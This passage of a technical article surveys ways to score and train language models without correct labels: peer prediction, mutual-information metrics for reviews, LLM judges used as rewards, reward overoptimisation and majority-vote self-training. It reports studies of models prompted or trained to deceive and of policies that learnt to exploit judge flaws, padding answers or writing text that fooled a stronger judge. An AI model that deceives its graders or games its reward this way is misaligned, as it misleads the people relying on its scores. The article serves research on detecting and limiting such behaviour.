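The trend has exceptions. When SmolLM 360M predicted the answers of Qwen 2.5 3B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions, compared with only 44% when Qwen 2.5 3B predicted the answers of the larger Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen 2.5 7B was a good predictor for candidates of every size, with the honest copy scoring higher on 66% to 81% of questions.

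The models in these tests lied because they were prompted to, so Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learnt from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people. They found similar trends.

Most wrong answers in a benchmark are honest mistakes, and the method is worse at finding those. In another test, four candidate models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and Qiu and colleagues calculated the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct.

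| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the ordinary judge with the small models but worse with the large ones. The 7B judge had the best result in the table. With a 7B predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

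Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous variable with one that can only be right or wrong. That can't be the main reason, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness. The difference between the variables also doesn't explain the negative correlations.

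### Training on the scores

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores for training. They first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions, and SmolLM 135M served as the predictor. This gave 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. They trained the less truthful model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

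The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost and did better than one trained on ratings from Mistral 7B, a judge about 50 times the size of the predictor. This is impressive for such a weak predictor, but three of the four copies were honest, so many of the pairs probably contrasted an honest answer with a deliberate lie. Training an undamaged Llama on the scores hardly changed its accuracy.

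Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. But the pairs were fixed before training, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones the predictor overrated.

### GEM and the scoring of peer reviews

Peer prediction also suits tasks that have no single correct answer, such as reviewing a scientific paper. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) scores a review $x$ by how much it helps a model predict another review $y$ of the same paper, and $y$ doesn't have to be a good review. Its metric, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), uses the same difference of logarithms as Qiu and colleagues.

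Two reviews can help predict each other just because they share a style or a topic. GPT-4o therefore first rewrites all the reviews in a uniform style. A variant called GEM-S also shows the predictor the paper's abstract, $z$, in both cases:

$$\log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(y \mid z).$$

A review that only repeats the abstract then earns almost nothing.

The researchers compared the scores with an instructor's grades (A, B or C) for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals from a machine-learning course. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o as an ordinary judge. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation was 0.30.

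GPT-4o therefore matched the instructor slightly better, but its scores were easier to inflate. In a test on reviews of 300 papers from a machine-learning conference, replacing a human review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone raised the score from GPT-4o by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered the score from GEM-S by 0.57. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's scores slightly but not GEM's. GPT-4o was more sensitive to missing content. Deleting every other sentence lowered its scores by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for both versions of GEM.

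Several language models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and GEM-S. But when the predictor also had the strengths and weaknesses that a paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. The models had apparently gained points by repeating those statements.

GEM needs probabilities that hosted models often don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead ask a judge whether two texts describe the same source. Their score is the share of matching pairs the judge recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. This has the same form as $p+q-1$, the measure of how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

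They tested it by checking whether a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one manipulated or careless text. For translations and summaries, the faithful pair scored higher 70% to 77% of the time, and the rate stayed above 70% on one set of summaries after changes to the texts' surface form. For peer reviews the rate was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two reviewers can read the same paper carefully and still write reviews with little in common.

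*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a later comparison on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Ordinary judges again matched human ratings best, and scores based on mutual information were harder to manipulate. The most robust score splits the other text into separate claims and asks a model whether the candidate's text supports each one. It then subtracts the candidate's support for claims taken from an unrelated text, so vague statements that would fit any text add little to the score.

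The comparison also shows that the theoretical protection partly holds when a model only estimates mutual information. If the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. But this error limit must also hold for every manipulated text, including texts unlike any in the predictor's training data.

### When the other answers are wrong too

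A wrong answer also helps predict other answers that share its mistake. Suppose most candidates answer that the rolling circle makes three turns, and the predictor initially gives that answer a probability of 0.60. A source with the answer 3 might raise this probability to 0.80 and score +0.29, while a source with the correct answer, 4, might lower it to 0.50 and score −0.18.

In principle, the predictor could learn that this source often catches tricks that the others miss. The answer 4 would then suggest a trick question, and the probability that the target answers 3 might rise to 0.90, which would give the source +0.41. But a weak model would have to infer this from three examples. Shared mistakes are common enough for this to matter, since Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

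Qiu and colleagues tested a similar case by varying the number of deceptive models in a pool of four. With Mistral 7B as the predictor, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when only one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With the much smaller SmolLM 360M, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The method therefore doesn't simply favor the majority, but like a majority vote, it can fail when too many of the models are deceptive.

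A model gets no credit for information that no other model has, because that information doesn't help predict the other models' answers. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied pool of models, so that no model can ever rule out that another has the same information. This may keep a model from withholding information, but it doesn't help a benchmark measure a candidate that is ahead of all the others.

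Including human writing in the pool can help, and GEM depends on it. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o had written all the reviews, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

The theorems describe an equilibrium, which is what models would do if they were trying to maximise the score. The models a benchmark usually tests were never trained on the score and have no information about it, so the theorems give little assurance that the method works for them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory alone would justify using the method only on models trained with it, so the case for using it on other models depends on the experiments.

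The scores are also relative, since they depend on the predictor and the rest of the pool. A candidate's score can rise when a closely related model with similar answers is added. A hospital could learn from the scores which of two models ranked higher, but not whether either was right often enough to use.

A benchmark that scores answers this way would also have to choose a predictor. In the test of honest mistakes, changing the predictor moved the correlation between scores and correctness from 0.19 to −0.16. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best.

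## What a reward needs that a benchmark does not

If a model can score answers well enough to rank other models, a developer could use its scores as the reward and train without labels too. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average reward over many prompts. A benchmark score is also such an average, so when the same judge supplies both, they measure the same thing. Each update turns the policy into a slightly different model, so training is in effect a search for the model with the highest benchmark score. If the judge ranked every possible model correctly, this search would lead to the best one.

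A benchmark only has to rank a few fixed models correctly, and those models normally haven't been trained to score well with its judge. GRPO compares one policy's answers to the same prompt, so a judge used as the reward has to rank those answers correctly and keep doing so as training changes the policy.

Some errors therefore matter for one use and not the other. Suppose the judge's score for an answer $y$ from model $m$ to prompt $x$ is

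$$\tilde{s} = s + b_x + c_m + e_y,$$

where $s$ is the true score, $b_x$ is an error that affects every answer to the prompt, $c_m$ is an error that affects everything the model writes, and $e_y$ is specific to the answer. If all candidates answer the same prompts, $b_x$ moves their scores equally, and $e_y$ averages out as long as it is unrelated to which model wrote the answer. Only $c_m$ can change the ranking. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes both $b_x$ and $c_m$, because all the answers in a group share a prompt and a model. That leaves $e_y$, the error that a benchmark can average away.

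### A judge that can rank but not train

A judge could recognise which model wrote an answer and score it by that model's reputation. If models A, B and C were known to be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the judge would give every answer from A a 0.9, every answer from B a 0.8 and every answer from C a 0.7. This would rank the three models correctly without checking any answers. But if a developer used the same judge to train B, all 16 answers in a group would score 0.8, whether right or wrong, so every advantage would be zero and B would learn nothing.

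Real judges do read the answers, but their scores may still be too close together to be useful. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over the answers that a policy is likely to give,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)].$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the true score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward across the model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If $V$ is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is 10 times larger. The bound applies even to a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly, so a perfectly accurate reward can train a model more slowly than a much less accurate one. The variance also depends on the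 policy being trained, so the same reward can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

The theory covers plain gradient ascent on the average reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences between scores, but also random errors. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward could work better than training on the true one if the imperfect reward spread the answers' scores further apart.

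### Good scores and poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how well real judges choose between answers to the same prompt. Its main test used best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. As in GRPO, only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt matter.

GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, from 0 to 100. Across the whole set, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which might satisfy many developers. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

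Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives all of those answers low scores will have a higher correlation without being any better at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27.

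GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 which was better instead of scoring each one cut ties from 60% to 4%. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%, although some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflated both figures. But comparing pairs did worse than separate scores in a best-of-four test that accounted for the resources the comparisons used.

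Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A better judge helps, but even GPT-5.2 missed almost a third of the possible improvement. These figures are approximate because the reference scores are only a proxy for quality.

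In training, all the answers come from one model, which probably makes them harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested this case in a pilot with 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The sample is too small to trust the exact percentage, and Landesberg didn't train a model on any of these scores. Still, the results show that a developer can't infer how useful a judge is as a reward from its overall correlation with labels. Landesberg accepts that the overall correlation can be the right measure for ranking models.

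### A reward that can train but not rank

The majority-vote reward gives a 1 to every answer that matches the most common answer among the model's own samples, and a 0 to the rest. Suppose model A gives the same wrong answer to a question all 16 times. Model B gives the right answer 12 times and a different wrong answer each of the other four times. A's average reward is 1 and B's is 0.75. If this happened on every question, a benchmark based on this reward would give A a perfect score even though all its answers were wrong.

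But for training B on this question, the same reward works exactly as well as correct labels. B's most common answer is right, so each of the 12 right answers has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73, as it would with correct labels. A's higher average does no harm because the reward only has to compare B's answers with one another. When B's most common answer is wrong, the reward reinforces the mistake, so its usefulness depends on how often that happens and on whether the mistakes accumulate.

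### Optimising a slightly wrong score

A judge with a slight preference for longer answers can work well in a benchmark and fail in training. Suppose it scores answers from 0 to 10, giving each answer its quality plus 0.2 points for every 100 words. Models A and B both write about 300 words per answer, and A's answers have an average quality of 8.0 and B's 7.5. The judge adds about 0.6 points to both averages, giving 8.6 and 8.1, and still ranks the models correctly.

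A developer then trains B on these scores. Every 100 words of padding lowers an answer's quality by 0.1 points but raises the judge's score by 0.1, because the length bonus is larger than the loss. A padded answer therefore scores higher than a concise one to the same prompt, so training makes longer answers more likely. When B's answers reach 1,300 words, their quality has fallen to 6.5 and their score has risen to 9.1. The judge now ranks B above A, so the benchmark no longer works for these two models either.

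GRPO can also turn a grader's slight preference into a strong training signal. In a group of two answers with different scores, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the scores differ by 0.1 points or by 5. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a slight preference about length can therefore determine which one the policy learns to favor.

Not every error causes this kind of decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every answer's score. Its scores are wrong, but using it to select the best of any number of answers can't systematically lower their quality. The decline depends on whether the error is larger for the kinds of answers that optimisation makes more common.

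*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives figures for real models before and after training. Two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learnt to solve school mathematics problems with a judge's verdicts as their only reward. The judge in the table, Qwen2.5-3B, saw no reference answers.

| Policy | Accuracy before | Accepted before | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accepted after 150 steps |
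|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33% | 57% | 25% | 91% |
| 1.5B | 61% | 69% | 59% | 90% |

Before training, the judge ranked the two models correctly. After training, it rated them about equally, although one was more than twice as accurate as the other. It also accepted far more answers from the trained 0.5B model than from the untrained 1.5B model, which was right much more often. Wang set the threshold for accepting an answer separately for each policy, so comparisons between policies are approximate.

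A stronger judge, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the two models correctly, but 150 steps of training on its grades did not raise their accuracy. It accepted one solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Training on correct labels with the same settings raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct labels, so the judge alone does not explain its failure to improve.

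### Reward overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising an imperfect score so far that the true score stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

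The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain and $\beta$ is how quickly it wears off. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

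Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Random noise in the proxy's scores doesn't explain the fall. If the noise were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, the share of each gain in the proxy's score that was real would be

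$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the gold score and the grader's error had equal variances, half of each gain in the grader's score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the grader's score but never fall. It would fall only if the grader made errors of another kind, such as the preference for length in the earlier example.

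Later research found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the problem there. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Qwen model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave the same answers climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not have made the two scores move in opposite directions.

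Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of $K$ from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$ in this model, further optimisation brings no gain and may make the policy worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so extra labels bring sharply diminishing returns. In the experiments, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments covered best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not include training a policy.

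A stronger judge doesn't always reveal the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges didn't reason, the gold judge's scores for the policies trained with them rose and then fell, as usual. When they did reason, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but the policies had learnt to write answers that deceived it. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that worthless answers have also won top scores on other automatic benchmarks.

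### Why a judge's accuracy predicts so little

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two judges that scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2. The policy's performance collapsed with the slightly more accurate judge and kept improving with the other. Poor reasons lay behind 37% of the more accurate judge's correct verdicts, compared with 20% of the other's. In the paper's example, a judge prefers a sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points. This gives the right verdict as long as sympathetic replies tend to have bullet points, but a policy in training can learn to use bullet points without being sympathetic. Two judges are too few to establish how often this explains a collapse.

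In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy had benchmark scores ranging from 55.5 to 68.5, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. One possible reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do no harm in training, or even help. Measures that account for these differences usually predict training results better, but the correlation can still be weak.

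The effect of a judge's flaw also depends on the policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplied how often a policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which the policy learnt to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. Several of the exploited judges had balanced accuracies of at least 93% on the policy's ordinary answers. Exploitation happened only on hard questions, where a bad answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group with a reward, and so has a large advantage.

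Lyu and colleagues had first taught the policy to give these bad answers occasionally. Without this initial training, such answers were extremely rare, and the policy exploited no flaw within 300 steps. A judge can therefore be safe for one policy and unsafe for another.

### When a good judge would also be a good reward

A judge that works as a benchmark would also work as a reward if it correctly ranked every policy that training could produce. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Skalse and others about "unhackable" rewards, which can never rise while the true score falls. Except in trivial cases, such a reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true score.

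A judge can make mistakes and still meet this condition. As with ranking candidates, the share of right answers it accepts, $p$, and the share of wrong answers it rejects, $q$, only need to stay constant and add up to more than 1. If $p+q$ is only just above 1, training will be slow but will still favour better policies. It is harder to keep $p$ and $q$ the same for every answer the policy could learn to write. For example, extra length or a confident tone must not make the judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

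A single update needs less than this. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that an update adds up contributions from many prompts, so errors that push the model in unrelated directions largely cancel. For a small Qwen model, they calculated the cosine between the average update from correct labels and the average update from other rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the update from other rewards points away from the one from correct labels.

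| How the labels were changed | Share wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 1.01 |
| According to the answer's length | 20% | 0.29 |
| According to the answer's length | 31% | −0.13 |

(The first value is slightly above 1 because of sampling error.) Random errors only shorten the average update. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the update's length is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, so with 20% wrong it is 60% as long. Errors that follow the same rule on every prompt add up instead. For training, the number of mistakes a judge makes therefore matters less than whether they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

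The majority-vote reward passed this test because its mistakes were specific to each question. Training on correct labels still produced a better model, so updates that point in the right direction on average don't guarantee an equally good result after many steps.

Over a whole training run, the judge must also be right about kinds of answers that the policy didn't give at the start. A developer can reduce the risk of misgrading these answers by keeping the policy close to its starting point or by stopping early. But the judge's score keeps rising after the true score has peaked, so it can't show when to stop. To decide that, the developer needs correct labels for the policy's latest answers, from people or from an exact check such as running code.

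## Training on a model's agreement with itself

The easiest substitute for correct labels is the most common answer among the model's own attempts at a question. The majority-vote reward treats this answer as a pseudo-label and rewards attempts that agree with it. On maths questions, the most common answer is usually more reliable than a single attempt. Training with this reward has raised some models' scores almost as much as training on real labels would, but long runs have also ended with a model giving the same answer to every question.

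### Test-time reinforcement learning

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the questions of the test they were about to take, without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and a program extracts the final result from each and takes the most common one as a pseudo-label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the 64 answers, rewarding those that match the pseudo-label. The process repeats each time a question comes up again, so the pseudo-label can change as the model does.

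TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four tests from 31.1% to 54.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose less, from 26.8% to 35.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it hadn't trained on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zuo and colleagues compared TTRL with training on the test's real answers, which would normally be cheating and so gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. TTRL came close to that limit.

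Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36.3% of the medium-difficulty problems in MATH-500 but only 25.9% of the easiest ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words), out of a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. The untrained model probably failed many easy problems because it rambled or reached the limit. Training on a vote can teach a model to finish its answers even if it teaches no mathematics.

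Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards on the AIME were right, even though the pseudo-label was initially right for only 37% of the questions. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does unless it matches the pseudo-label. They call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong pseudo-label still gives the right reward. This happened often because the untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

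Mostly correct rewards can still produce a bad update. Suppose that 3 of 16 answers give the same wrong number, 1 is right, and the other 12 are wrong in different ways. The vote gives the correct reward to those 12 answers, or 75% of the group. But GRPO turns the rewards into an advantage of +2.08 for the three matching wrong answers and −0.48 for everything else, including the right answer. With correct labels, the right answer would have had +3.87. On this question, the vote trains the model to repeat its mistake, so rewards that are correct by luck can't be the main reason the method works.

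Other label-free rewards use the model's next-token probabilities instead of a vote. A confidence reward such as self-certainty is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates for each next token. An entropy reward rises as the model's average uncertainty about the next token falls.

### How the majority answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards have the same basic effect of making a model more confident in the answers it is already most likely to give. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) For majority voting, this effect follows from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy.

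Take a single question, and let $m$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. Hold the pseudo-label fixed and let $x$ be the new probability of that answer. All the other answers earn the same reward of 0, so the best policy keeps their relative proportions as they were. The objective is then

$$x - \beta\left[x \ln\frac{x}{m} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-m}\right].$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

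$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \frac{1}{\beta},$$

so the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Solving for $x$,

$$x = \frac{m e^{1/\beta}}{m e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}.$$

If $m = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, the new probability is $1.087/1.687$, or about 0.64. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If it is right, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 64%. If it is wrong and the right answer had a probability of 30%, accuracy falls to 18%.

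He and colleagues then repeat the calculation from the new policy. The majority answer's probability goes from 64% to 83% to 93%, and passes 99% by the sixth round. They prove that this probability converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Each real update goes only part of the way to the optimum, but the trend is the same. When they trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote, the majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

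This convergence depends on measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the optimum in the example would stay at 64% however long training lasted. But $\beta$ is often too small for a fixed reference to help. With the value of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1, $e^{1/\beta}$ is so large that the best policy would give the majority answer almost every time.

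*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a vote can go wrong. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. More samples make the first error rarer but don't fix the second. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote among 5 samples is right 32% of the time, while a vote among 65 is right only about 5% of the time. Without outside supervision, a developer generally can't detect the second error, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes checking answers with a tool before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes from one training round to the next.

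### Early gains and later collapse

To test the effect of long training, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority votes among its own answers and once with correct labels. On three competition tests, the model trained on votes at first matched or outperformed the other. Its accuracy later fell, while its reward for agreeing with itself continued to rise.

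They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for five label-free rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly.
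- With a reward equal to the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote answers that were too short. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short answers score higher.
- With two versions of the entropy reward, the model repeated itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, which lowers the average uncertainty.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards on three models. The table shows average scores over nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability.

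| Training reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Correct labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |

Training on the majority vote achieved 75% to 83% of the gain from training on correct labels. But when a run collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best score on a validation set. A developer without labels wouldn't know which checkpoint to keep.

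He et al. also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using an entropy reward instead of a vote. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

Training on one problem could still improve the answers to another. He and colleagues picked six problems on which a wrong answer usually got the highest reward, and trained the model on each one separately. Afterwards, the model correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong. The model had also learned to answer those two correctly when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

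The model remained stable for 600 steps of majority-vote training on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more its accuracy eventually fell while the reward rose. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much elsewhere, which would explain why TTRL worked on tests as small as the AIME. For one run, they chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was wrong. After the first 100 steps none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet the model's scores on two competition tests improved.

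That improvement can't have come from learning the correct answers to the training problems. Part of it may be specific to Qwen, since Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. But their main explanation for why wrong votes do so little harm is more general.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Each training update combines contributions from a whole batch of questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, with batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority vote therefore has little effect on the question it concerns. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimated that the whole batch's update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

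Errors of equal size from a hundred questions add up to a hundred times the size of one error if they all point the same way, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated, because most of them cancel. The useful part of the update points in a partly shared direction, because better reasoning on one question tends to help with others. As the batch grows, this shared part grows faster than errors in unrelated directions.

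Wilson and colleagues measure the effect by splitting the update from votes into two parts. If $G_{\text{label}}$ is the update that correct labels would have produced from the same answers, then

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \gamma)\,G_{\text{label}} + E,$$

where $E$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{label}}$. The number $\gamma$ is the shrinkage, the share of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. It makes the step shorter but doesn't turn it. $E$ is the misdirection, which does turn the step. If $R$ is the size of $E$ relative to $G_{\text{label}}$, the cosine between the two updates is

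$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^2 + R^2}}.$$

After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a shrinkage of 0.02, which means the majority-vote update contained 98% of the correct update. The misdirection was 0.24, and the cosine between the two updates was 0.97, which is an angle of about 14 degrees.

Even two updates from correct labels differ if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions in half and compared the updates from the two halves. The table shows the results for five models before any training.

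| Model | Labels compared with labels | Votes compared with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The votes agreed with the labels about as well as the labels agreed with themselves. After correcting for noise from the limited number of questions, the cosine was within 0.02 of 1 for all five models.

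Wilson and colleagues deliberately added errors to the rewards, and their results show why this works for votes but not for every reward. Flipping 31% of the correct rewards at random left the corrected cosine at about 1, whereas flipping the same share according to answer length turned the average update slightly away from the correct one. Majority-vote errors resembled the random flips. The vote may favour an answer that drops a minus sign on one question and an answer that misreads a condition on another, and the corrections needed have little in common.

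Confidence rewards show a clearer pattern because they favour confident answers on every question. Even after Wilson and colleagues removed the effect of answer length, self-certainty had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

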